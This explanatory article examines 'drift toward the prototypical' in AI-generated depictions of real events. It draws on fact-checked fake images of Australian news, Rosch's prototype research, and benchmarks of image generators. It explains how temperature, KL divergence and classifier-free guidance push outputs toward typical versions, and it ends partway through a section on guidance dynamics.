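# Drift toward the prototypical in AI depictions of real events

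## What it means for a depiction to drift toward the typical

Drift toward the prototypical is a possible fault in AI depictions of real events. A generator with this fault depicts a typical fire or arrest, for example, instead of the one that happened. It omits or changes event-specific details, the facts that distinguish one real event from others of its kind, such as the state of a building or who attacked whom.

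In October 2026, AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking service of the news agency Australian Associated Press, published several possible examples of this drift in Summers's *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*. The article examined Aussie News Today, a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka that poses as an Australian news site. After a fire broke out on 26 September at the former Austral Picture Theatre in the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood, the page posted an AI-generated video of a grand building in flames, although the real theatre was dilapidated before the fire.

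The building did have some distinctive features, though. The Heritage Council of Victoria's *Austral Picture Theatre (Former)*, an entry in the state's heritage database, describes a rendered facade in the Greek revival style, with a stepped parapet and wreaths, above an altered ground level. Storey of Melbourne's *Two cinema interiors, Richmond and Collingwood* (2020), a heritage blog post updated after the fire, calls the design fairly simple and the audience very local. The cinema closed in 1959 and became a series of shops, the last of which sold rugs. The building housed an immersive theatre show in 2023–24, and the author thinks it then stood empty. The video showed a theatre on fire but left out most of these details.

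The same page illustrated an alleged stabbing on 5 October at the Dendy cinema in Newtown, Sydney. The image showed the cinema on a street corner, though the real one is not on a corner, and gave it a different logo. Summers found similar fake images of a car hitting a crowd of rugby league supporters in Newcastle and of an army vehicle rollover that killed a soldier near Darwin.

These cases cannot show that an AI model caused the changes. The prompts are unknown, and the page, whose images Summers's headline calls clickbait, had a motive to exaggerate. Other pages behave similarly. Driver, in *AI images of double-amputee MP spread by disinformation pages*, reported in November 2026 that foreign-run Facebook pages were posting AI images in an apparent attempt to send readers to websites full of advertising. Lee, in *AI images flood Facebook after anti-Hanson student protests*, described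 AI pictures and videos that exaggerated the crowds at real protests in August. An operator who wants clicks might have asked for a magnificent theatre, in which case the generator followed the prompt. Or the operator might have typed only that a theatre in Collingwood was on fire, and the generator made it magnificent. The video could look the same either way. Fact-checkers also pick out conspicuous fakes, so a handful of their cases doesn't show how often such changes happen.

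### Prototypes

The idea that some members of a category are more typical than others owes much to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. She doubted the older view that everyday categories have definitions and that everything meeting a category's definition belongs to it equally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture, vehicles and weapons, from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example or no member at all). The instructions illustrated this with dogs, describing a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as less so.

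The students agreed closely. When Rosch randomly split them into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1.

To find out what makes an item typical, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, twenty from each of six categories. Each attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's total was the sum of its attributes' scores. Items with high totals tended to be the ones people had rated most typical. Chairs, for example, share many attributes with other furniture, while telephones share very few. Typical items also shared fewer attributes with other categories. By these measures, the Austral was a poor example of a theatre because it had lost features that theatres share and acquired those of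 a shop.

The prototype, the most typical member of a category, need not be the most common one. Storey of Melbourne counted 22 fully intact interiors among the surviving old cinemas, and eight were very plain halls. Many people would still picture something more ornate if asked to imagine an old cinema, but this is a guess, because Rosch's ten categories did not include buildings. A study of drift would need to collect ratings for cinemas before it called the grand ones typical.

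In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch also warned against taking the word "prototype" too literally, calling it a "convenient grammatical fiction" for what are really judgments of degree. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, but their ratings don't show that anyone's mind holds a master copy of a bird. Similarly, saying that a depiction has drifted toward the prototype means that people would judge it a better example of its category than the real event was. It doesn't imply anything about how the model represents theatre fires internally.

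Typicality also depends on context. People name different animals when asked for a typical African animal than when asked for a typical American pet. Rosch argued that when an experiment gives no context, people supply their own, probably the one they consider normal. Rosch extended the idea to events through scripts, the predictable sequences of actions that make up familiar occasions. In the script for a restaurant visit, people enter, go to a table, order, eat and pay. Typical objects are those that fit the expected parts in such a sequence. The research on events was only at the pilot stage, with students in a seminar listing what they had done on particular days, so there was much less evidence for prototypes of events than for prototypes of furniture and fruit.

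### How models produce words and images

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program selects a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

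P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here c is the prompt, including any source article, and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the output. In the main stage of training, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

Suppose a model is writing a summary and has produced the words "Fire tore through the". If its training text often continued such sentences with "historic theatre", the model will give "historic" a fairly high probability. A source article about an abandoned theatre should raise the probability of "abandoned". By how much depends on how the model has learned to use its sources, and "historic" may still be more probable.

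Many image generators use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture by small steps. Training runs in the opposite direction. A program takes a captioned image and adds noise to it:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The original image is x₀, the noise is ε, and xₜ is the mixture. The number aₜ sets the proportions, so the mixture is almost clean when aₜ is near 1 and almost all noise when it is near 0. A neural network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program added. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise given the user's prompt, and removes part of it. It repeats the estimate and removal, often for tens of steps. Video generators commonly apply the same procedure to many frames together.

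In the first steps, the canvas holds almost no information, so the network's estimate depends almost entirely on the prompt and on what training images with similar captions looked like. These steps tend to settle the broad layout, such as a building's size and outline, and later steps fill in edges and texture. If a prompt mentions a burning theatre but not its condition, the building's appearance therefore depends largely on the model's prior, which is what the model treats as probable before using the particular prompt or source.

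Neither procedure compares the output with the event. A model that finished training before 26 September 2026 cannot have learned anything about the Austral fire. It might have learned something about the building, but it can get facts about the fire only from the prompt or from material that the user or the software supplies.

### Omission, substitution and invention

A depiction can depart from the facts of an event in three ways. Omission leaves a fact out, as a summary of the Collingwood fire would if it didn't mention that the theatre was abandoned. Substitution replaces a fact with a different detail, as the Facebook video did when it showed a grand building instead of a dilapidated one. Invention adds something for which the source gives no basis. The image of the army accident included a military helicopter, but Summers's account mentions none. If the operator had no information about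 a helicopter, it is an invention even if one was there.

A sentence can leave out a building's condition, but a picture has to show the walls and windows in some state, so a fact missing from the prompt readily becomes a substitution in the image. An omission in a text has a similar effect later, in the reader's mind. If Rosch was right that people fill a gap with the normal context, someone who reads only that a theatre burned down will imagine an ordinary theatre. Omitting an unusual detail therefore matters more than omitting a typical one. A summary that drops "abandoned" moves the reader's picture toward the typical fire, while one that drops the fact that firefighters used hoses hardly changes it.

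Many errors have nothing to do with typicality. The Newcastle image, for example, had garbled writing on the emergency workers' uniforms. Real uniforms have legible writing, so this error made the image less like a typical emergency scene. A fact-checker would be right to count it as an error, but researchers studying drift should treat it as evidence against the hypothesis or exclude it.

Low variety is another distinct fault, and it can only be seen across a set of outputs. In its severe form, mode collapse, a model keeps producing a few similar outputs. A generator that returned the same boarded-up shopfront for every theatre fire would have almost no variety, yet it would get the Austral roughly right. Another generator could produce a hundred different theatres and still get the Austral wrong because all of them were splendid.

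Social stereotyping concerns groups of people. A generator that shows almost every nurse as a woman reproduces a stereotype, and researchers call this stereotype amplification when women appear more often than a stated baseline, such as the share of women among nurses. They can measure this without reference to any real event. Stereotyping and drift toward the typical occur together when a picture of a particular male nurse receiving an award shows a woman.

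### A test for drift

To show drift, researchers need many depictions of many events, and they need to fix a measure of what is typical before they look at the outputs. Otherwise they can call whatever the model produces typical. One wrong detail is not enough, even when it looks suggestive. In the Newtown image, a corner site might be more typical of a cinema than the real site, but nobody has asked people to rate how typical either site is, and it is hard to say what a typical logo would be.

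If depictions drift toward the typical, errors should replace unusual details with usual ones more often than the reverse, and they should become more frequent as the event becomes less typical.

A comparison of changes toward the typical with changes away from it has to use rates, because usual events outnumber unusual ones. An invented example has 100 theatre fires, 90 in working theatres and 10 in derelict ones, and three generators that depict the building's condition differently.

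| Generator | Derelict shown as working (of 10) | Working shown as derelict (of 90) | Drift toward the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the condition wrong one time in five, whichever it is | 2 (20%) | 18 (20%) | No |
| Ignores the facts and shows a derelict theatre one time in ten | 9 (90%) | 9 (10%) | Yes |
| Always shows a working theatre | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) | Yes |

Raw error counts would be misleading here. The generator that errs evenly would look biased toward dereliction, because it makes 18 errors in that direction and 2 in the other. The generator that ignores the facts would look balanced, although it gets nine of the ten derelict theatres wrong. It shows the right overall proportion of derelict buildings, so a study of only its output as a whole would reveal no fault. The generator that always shows a working theatre goes further and omits derelict buildings altogether.

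Unusual events are often rare in the training data, and a model may simply make more errors of every kind about rare things. An increase in errors is evidence of drift only if the additional errors lean toward the typical. Random errors can also look like drift. On a scale from ruined to magnificent, a depiction of a complete ruin can err only toward magnificence, so random mistakes alone will make the building look better than it was. Buildings in the middle of the scale are more informative because a mistake about them can go either way. If most of the mistakes still make the building grander, and people do rate grand theatres as more typical, chance is a poor explanation.

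Even a clear result would not identify the cause. If a user always asked for grand buildings, the errors would skew the same way as if the generator was biased toward such buildings. Researchers therefore have to know, and preferably control, what the prompt contained before they attribute drift to the generator.

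## How details missing from the prompt are filled in

The prompt "a fire at a theatre in Collingwood" fits a great many events. It doesn't say whether the theatre was open, how big it was, when the fire started or whether anyone was hurt, and a picture has to settle most of these things anyway. A formula describes how the possibilities combine:

p(x | c) = Σₑ p(x | e) · p(e | c)

Here c is the prompt, e is an event that could fit it, and x is the output. The probability of an event given the prompt is p(e | c), and the probability of an output given the event is p(x | e). Multiplying the two and summing over all the events gives the probability of the output given the prompt. A network's outputs can vary as if it first chose an event and then drew it, though it doesn't have to work that way.

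If the training data covered the real event and the prompt identifies it, the model can assign most of the probability to the details of that event. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over combinations of details from similar events. A model trained before the Austral burned would draw on older theatre fires, and perhaps on fires in other public buildings.

### Accurate probabilities and wrong details

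This produces errors even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose four details of a theatre fire matter: whether the building is in use, whether it still has its original street front, whether the fire starts at night and whether the roof survives. Each detail takes its usual value in 80% of fires, independently of the others. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its probabilities match these frequencies. Now a fire breaks out in a derelict theatre with an altered front, while the other two details are as usual. If the prompt mentions only a theatre fire, the chance that the model gets all four details right is

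0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 2.6%

It will show a fire with four usual details 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, which is sixteen times as often.

The errors also lean toward the usual, as they do whenever a generator reproduces the overall proportions but doesn't account for the particular case. This happens even though nothing has distorted what the model learned. Sampling methods that sharpen the probabilities would lower the 2.6% further, but the error occurs without them.

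Adding even one or two details to the prompt makes a full match much more likely. If the user says that the theatre was derelict and the model always follows the prompt, the chance of a full match rises to 12.8%. Mentioning the altered front as well raises it to 64%. Real details also depend on one another. Derelict theatres probably have altered fronts more often than working ones, so mentioning dereliction might improve both details. But real pictures contain far more than four details. With twenty independent details, the model would fully match even a fire that was typical in every respect only about 1% of the time. Some mismatch is almost certain, so the user has to decide which details are worth stating.

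Real generators learn from captioned pictures, and photographers choose what to photograph, so the pictures aren't a random sample of fires. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) examined what image generators show when a prompt leaves an attribute open. They wrote prompts, such as "A table in a living room", about 30 everyday objects and scored the attributes in the resulting images with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. All four generators they tested favoured passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds.

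To look for the source of these defaults, Teotia and colleagues trained a version of one generator on a known collection of images. The imbalances in its output correlated with those in the training images at 0.85. Flying birds were an exception, since they were fairly common in the training images but rare in the output. A generator that exaggerated every imbalance could have an equally high correlation, so this result doesn't show that the generator reproduced the imbalances at their original size.

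*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this filling-in "attribute hallucination". In one of its examples, the prompt "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, tiered, white cake. The label seems harsh for a single picture, since the model has to choose some colour when the prompt doesn't give one. It fits better when every cake comes out white, or when the user wanted a picture of a particular cake that wasn't white.

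### Rare and recent events

The fewer examples of something the training data contains, the more a model has to rely on examples of other things. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) tested language models on factual questions and counted, for each one, the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts. Giving a model relevant documents to consult made its accuracy depend less on how many such documents were in its training data.

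*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose or distort rare facts and warns that existing evaluations obscure the problem.

Early studies of image generators found a similar weakness. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), a classifier correctly identified only about half of the Stable Diffusion images for the rarest quarter of classes, although many of those classes had appeared thousands of times in the training data. The classifier may have made some of the mistakes itself. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that performance rises with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. For image generators, however, the measure was an aesthetics score, which does not show whether a picture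 is accurate.

These results don't show what the wrong images depicted, but *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) does for prompts in which one thing acts on another. When the combination was very rare in the training data, failed images tended to leave out one of the two things. When the combination was common, failed images showed both things but seemed to replace the requested action with a more common one. Only the replacement of the action looks like drift toward the typical, so images of rare combinations can fail without such drift.

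A model has no training examples of an event that happened after it was trained. *Mind-Brush* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) included breaking-news scenes in a benchmark of prompts that require outside knowledge or reasoning. An image passed only if an AI judge found that it met every item on a checklist drawn from sources such as news reports. In the category for special events, Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 50% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 passed 36%, and Qwen-Image, an open-weight generator from Alibaba, passed 8%. The researchers then built a system that searched the web and reasoned about the request before passing it to Qwen generators. This system passed 54% of the time, so missing information probably explains much of Qwen-Image's poor result.

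More recent generators also struggle with new things, even with web search. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, wrote 500 prompts from news published in July 2026. Each prompt asked for something new, such as a team kit or a car, in an invented scene, without describing the new thing's appearance. The best commercial generator, Nano Banana 2, scored 34.9 out of 100 with its built-in search. Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 with its own search and 58.9 when given reference pictures from a search model that Li and colleagues had trained.

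The prompts cover only difficult cases, in which at least half of the image search results showed the wrong thing. A search for a club's new kit, for example, also returns last season's. A generator that copied the old kit would replace something new with its established version, which resembles drift, but the scores don't record how often this happened. The prompts concern objects and designs rather than news events, which may be harder or easier.

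### Prompts the model does not recognise

Some prompts give the model almost no information. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) found that the image generator Midjourney returned nearly identical pictures for unrelated prompts that it apparently didn't recognise. For example, "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from food scavenged from garbage dumps, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

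The researchers first identified ten such default images by writing unusual prompts themselves. They then grouped more than 750,000 Midjourney images by visual similarity and searched for groups whose prompts had little in common. This search also found default images produced by prompts that users had written. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar prompts lead to generic regions of the model's internal space, but they couldn't inspect those regions directly because Midjourney is a closed system.

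A default image is not a prototype of what the user asked for. A woman under a cloud, for example, is not a good example of a dish. Most users rarely see default images, because a familiar word in the prompt determines the picture instead. Simonen and colleagues observe that even "donald" may bring a particular US president into a picture. If someone asked for a fire at the Austral, a model that had never learned the name would therefore probably still show a fire. The name would add little, and the word "fire" would lead the model to show a typical one.

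### When the prompt states the unusual detail

Stating an unusual detail in the prompt often overrides the default. The generators that Teotia and colleagues tested drew passenger planes and wooden tables by default, but they could draw military planes and glass tables when asked. In other cases the default is harder to override. A similar conflict can occur in language models when a source article contradicts the model's prior.

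*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that agree with a default with requests that go against it. The researchers started from two collections of human-written stereotypes and used a language model to turn each stereotype into three prompts for the same scene. The neutral prompt leaves an attribute open, as in "a mover helping with relocation". For this scene, the stereotype prompt asks for a man and the anti-stereotype prompt asks for a woman. Qwen-Image made three images for each prompt, starting from different random noise. The researchers kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 prompt sets for which at least one of two AI judges placed the neutral images closer to the stereotype than to its opposite. They then asked an AI judge which attribute each image showed, without telling it whether the prompt had requested one.

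Of the neutral images, 52% showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. A second judge was more cautious and put the figures at 37% and 3.5%. These figures don't describe prompts in general, because the researchers chose scenes with a stereotyped default. Comparing scenes with weak and strong defaults is more informative. The table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral images showed the stereotype.

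| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeed | Requests for the opposite that succeed | Requests for the opposite that produce the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| One or two | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| All three | 97% | 54% | 31% |

Where the default is strongest, requests for the stereotype succeed 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. The gap widens as the default strengthens, mainly because requests for the stereotype succeed more often. Requests for the opposite don't become less successful, but the way they fail changes. Most failed images show neither attribute when there is no default, but about two-thirds show the stereotype when the default is strongest. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every image the researchers sampled.

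Across all scenes, 17% of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype, while 3% of requests for the stereotype produced the opposite. Drift would produce this asymmetry, although Dai and colleagues had left out most scenes in which the default ran the other way. The pattern held when they repeated the test on 300 of the sets with new random noise. The gap was wider on another generator, Stable Diffusion 3. In its strongest-default group, 96% of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with 38% of requests for the opposite.

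The results still don't prove that the default causes the failures, because some attributes are harder to draw than their opposites. For example, one set of prompts includes a smart chess player and a dumb one, and it isn't obvious what a dumb chess player should look like. The researchers identified four types of attribute that images rarely convey, including nationality and sexual orientation, but removing them barely changed the gap in the strongest group.

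Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken the defaults for neutral prompts. In one method, prompt rewriting, a language model revised the prompt to make the image less stereotypical. In the other, embedding steering, they altered the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode it for the image generator:

e′ = e + 2 · [Enc(opposite) − Enc(stereotype)]

Here e is the encoding of the neutral prompt, and the bracket is the encoding of a text that describes the opposite of the stereotype minus the encoding of one that describes the stereotype. Adding twice this difference to e moves it away from the stereotype.

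The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100. Images earned credit only if they still matched the prompt, and earned more if they showed less of the stereotype. Unmodified Qwen-Image scored 27.4. When the researchers supplied the stereotype that the prompt evoked, rewriting the prompt added 8.6 points and the best version of steering added 9.5, though steering left fewer images that matched the prompt. When software had to look up the stereotype in a database, it found the right one 40% of the time, and the gain was at most 2.9 points. Rewriting without information about the stereotype lowered the score by 0.8 points. For the prompt about a mover, it only added details such as work clothes.

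With a different AI judge, both methods still reduced stereotyping when they had the right information, but the combined score did not improve significantly. The tests used only neutral prompts, so they don't show whether either method could help when the generator fails to follow a request. They do suggest that a general instruction to avoid the usual would do little for a picture of the Austral, because someone has to know that the building was dilapidated.

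### Unusual objects and situations

Similar difficulties arise with subjects other than social groups. According to *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), prompts such as "A shrimp made of steel" still yield images that lean toward the ordinary object. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes an attempt to generate images that contradict a model's training priors. For a task about the direction of objects, the researchers rejected 78 of 158 candidate images. They considered this consistent with a bias toward familiar arrangements, but they had also rejected images for ambiguity and poor quality.

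In a larger comparison, *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used two prompts for each of 1,092 scenarios: an ordinary one, and one that changed a law of nature or society and stated the visible result. All 14 generators scored lower on the altered prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, with Google's Gemini as the judge, Nano Banana Pro's score fell from 0.93 to 0.76 and Qwen-Image's from 0.80 to 0.38. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which gave an altered image zero if the same generator's ordinary image had scored below 0.5. Altered laws may also be hard to draw for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

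Lei and colleagues also gave ten open generators 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, along with more common pairs for comparison. This test is closer to an unusual news event, which usually combines ordinary things in an uncommon way. Qwen-Image scored 0.97 on the common pairs and 0.86 on the rare ones, and no generator scored below 0.80. Rare combinations were therefore somewhat harder for these generators, but they could usually still produce them.

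The researchers also replaced the names of some objects and attributes in the altered-law prompts with descriptions, in case the names were triggering familiar images. All ten generators improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09.

The strongest generators still fail on much harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes a category of requests that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 27.8% of these tasks and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 in 23.0%, compared with 7.0% for the first GPT-Image model. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 reached 33.0%. But Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 scored lower on the benchmark as a whole, at 23.9% and 14.9% respectively, so conflict with common sense does not explain why they found it so hard.

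Some failures to follow a prompt aren't drift toward the usual. Teotia and colleagues found that one generator drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to draw closed wings when asked. Generators also put pillows on a bed when the prompt asked for a bed without pillows. This could be drift, since most beds have pillows, or the word "pillows" in the prompt could have caused it. A user who asks for a theatre with no audience may have the same problem.

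## How sampling favours the most probable version

The theatre-fire calculation was based on a program that draws each detail as often as the model's probabilities imply. Many programs instead choose more probable outputs more often than that, because these tend to read or look better. This practice is called mode-seeking, after the mode of a distribution, which is its most probable output or a local peak.

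To define mode-seeking exactly, let p be the model's distribution and q the distribution of what the program produces. Choose a cut-off t, and let A be the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability of at least t. Sampling is mode-seeking if

q(A) ≥ p(A) for every t, and q(A) > p(A) for at least one t

If the model gives working theatres 80% and derelict ones 20%, a mode-seeking program shows working theatres more than 80% of the time.

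The version of an event to which a model assigns the highest probability (the mode) can differ from the version people consider most typical (the prototype). Mode-seeking therefore causes drift toward the prototype only when the mode is closer to the prototype than the real event is.

### Covering both peaks or choosing one

Whether a model learns rare versions at all depends partly on how its training measures error. A common measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. With p as the real distribution and q as the model's, they are

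Forward: KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward KL averages over real cases, so it becomes large when the model gives almost no probability to something that happens fairly often. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it becomes large when the model often produces things that hardly ever happen. Reverse KL penalises a model only mildly for leaving something out.

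Forward and reverse KL give different results when a distribution has two peaks and the model is too simple to fit both. Suppose someone scores the condition of theatres that catch fire. Working theatres make up 80% of the total and score around 8, while derelict ones score around 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The model can learn only a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve centred on 6.8, with a standard deviation of 2.6. This curve covers both groups, but it puts 24% of theatres between 4 and 6, where only 2% of the real ones are. Minimising reverse KL gives a curve that nearly matches the working theatres, so the model produces almost no derelict ones.

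A model flexible enough to fit both peaks would make neither mistake, since both divergences are zero when q equals p. The main stage of a language model's training minimises forward KL, apart from a constant that the model can't affect. Image generators are trained similarly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that with a suitable weighting of noise levels, the noise-estimation error is proportional to a bound on the probability of the training images. Basic training therefore penalises a model heavily for dropping derelict theatres. If they disappear from the output, later training or the sampling method is a more likely cause.

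### Temperature and greedy decoding

A language model gives each possible next token a score, zᵢ. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program divides them by a number called the temperature, T, and applies the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities, pᵢ. At other temperatures, it uses qᵢ, which is proportional to pᵢ raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always takes the most probable token.

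Squaring the probabilities for each detail of the theatre fire raises the probability of the usual value from 80% to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%. The real fire had two usual details and two unusual ones. If the prompt mentions only a theatre fire, the chance of matching all four falls from 2.6% to 0.3%, while the chance of showing four usual details rises from 41% to 78%. A fire with four usual details is then 256 times as likely as the real one, up from 16 times.

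Sharpening has the opposite effect once the prompt states everything unusual, assuming the model always follows the prompt:

| Sampling | Usual value of each open detail | Full match if the prompt mentions only a theatre fire | Full match if it adds "derelict" | Full match if it also adds the altered front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 2.6% | 12.8% | 64% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 88% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 77% |
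| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 89% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last column, the prompt leaves out only usual details, so favouring the usual makes the picture more accurate. If the prompt also left out a single unusual detail, the same preference would make the picture less accurate.

In practice, the program sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, not of whole descriptions, so it can miss the most probable description. For example, after "Fire tore through the", a model might give "historic" 55% and "abandoned" 45%. After "historic", it gives "theatre" 60% and "cinema" 40%, while after "abandoned" it always continues with "theatre". The most probable phrase is "abandoned theatre", at 45%, but greedy decoding produces "historic theatre", at 33%, because it picks the more probable first word.

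Low temperature can also protect an unusual detail if a source article has made it probable enough. Suppose the article raises the probability of "abandoned" from 40% to 60%, and "historic" is the only alternative. A temperature of 0.5 would change the 40% to 31% and the 60% to 69%, while greedy decoding would change them to 0% and 100%. With only two options, sharpening makes the detail more likely if its probability is already above 50% and less likely if it is below.

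Another common method, top-p sampling, removes the least probable tokens. It keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With a share of 0.9, a word with a probability of 8% cannot appear if more probable words account for the other 92%. Some image generators also build pictures from tokens, and *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) used this setting with such generators, at a temperature of 1.

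### Classifier-free guidance

Simple ways of lowering the temperature don't work well in diffusion generators. According to Ho and Salimans, scaling the network's estimates or reducing the noise during sampling made the images blurry. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced a method that steers sampling with a separate image classifier. The method raised precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, but lowered recall, a measure of how much of the real variety they cover.

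Ho and Salimans found a way to do this without the classifier. During training, the program hides the caption from the network for a random share of the images, so the same network learns to estimate noise with and without a caption. Hiding 10% or 20% of the captions worked about equally well, and hiding half worked worse. To generate a picture, the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and combines the two noise estimates:

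ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the unfinished picture and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 it goes past that estimate. If the network estimates the noise at some point in the picture as 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then w = 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The noise estimate indicates which small changes would make the picture more probable. More precisely, it is proportional to the gradient of the log probability, with the sign reversed. Combining the estimates therefore combines the log probabilities:

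w · log p(x | c) + (1 − w) · log p(x) = log p(x | c) + (w − 1) · log [p(x | c) / p(x)]

By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) / p(x) equals p(c | x) / p(c), and p(c) is the same for every picture. The nominal target of guidance is therefore a distribution proportional to

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w−1)

The extra factor, p(c | x), is the probability that picture x has caption c, so a guidance scale above 1 favours the pictures that most clearly fit the caption.

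The nominal target of guidance changes the odds between two pictures only if the caption fits one of them better, whereas temperature exaggerates every difference in probability. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) gives the usual, broader summary that guidance sharpens the distribution and suppresses its rarer modes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a working theatre on fire has a 90% chance of carrying the caption "theatre fire", while a picture of a derelict theatre with a shopfront has a 30% chance because people might caption it "shop fire". If working theatres start out ahead by four to one, guidance with w = 3 raises the odds to 4 × (0.9 / 0.3)² = 36 to one, and their share rises from 80% to 97%. If 80% of the fires are at night and the caption fits night and day fires equally well, that share stays at 80%. The formula favours pictures that are easy to tell from other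 categories. Rosch and Mervis found that typical items share few attributes with other categories, so guidance will probably often favour typical ones.

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used two scores. The Inception score is higher when a classifier confidently recognises what the images show. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones as a group, and it worsens, by rising, when the images look wrong or lack variety. These are the results for images of 128 × 128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, with w as defined above:

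| Guidance w | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none beyond the prompt) | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 421 | 21.5 |

A little guidance improved both scores. Strong guidance made the images much easier to recognise, but as a group they resembled the real photographs less than unguided images did. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some parts of the data are underrepresented. Text-to-image generators often use strong guidance. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 at guidance strengths from 3.5 to 7.5 and found that measures of variety fell as guidance increased.

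Samplers don't draw exactly from the nominal target, however. At each step, the formula combines two distributions of noisy pictures, and this combination differs from what one would get by adding noise to the target itself. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the actual distribution for a sampler that adds no new noise along the way:

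r(x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w−1) · exp[−½ · w(w − 1) · D(x)]

D(x) measures how much the estimates with and without the prompt disagreed while picture x was being generated. With both estimates expressed as gradients, it is the sum of their squared differences, weighted by the noise rate. When w is above 1, pictures with large disagreement lose probability. In a toy model where the exact distributions were known, the samples closely matched this formula. The choice of sampler also affects the distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that two standard samplers with the same guidance produce different distributions, and neither is the nominal target.

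### What guidance does during sampling

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) followed sampling from start to finish for a prompt that several kinds of picture could satisfy. They represented each kind as a peak in a probability distribution and found that the effect of guidance changes as noise is removed.

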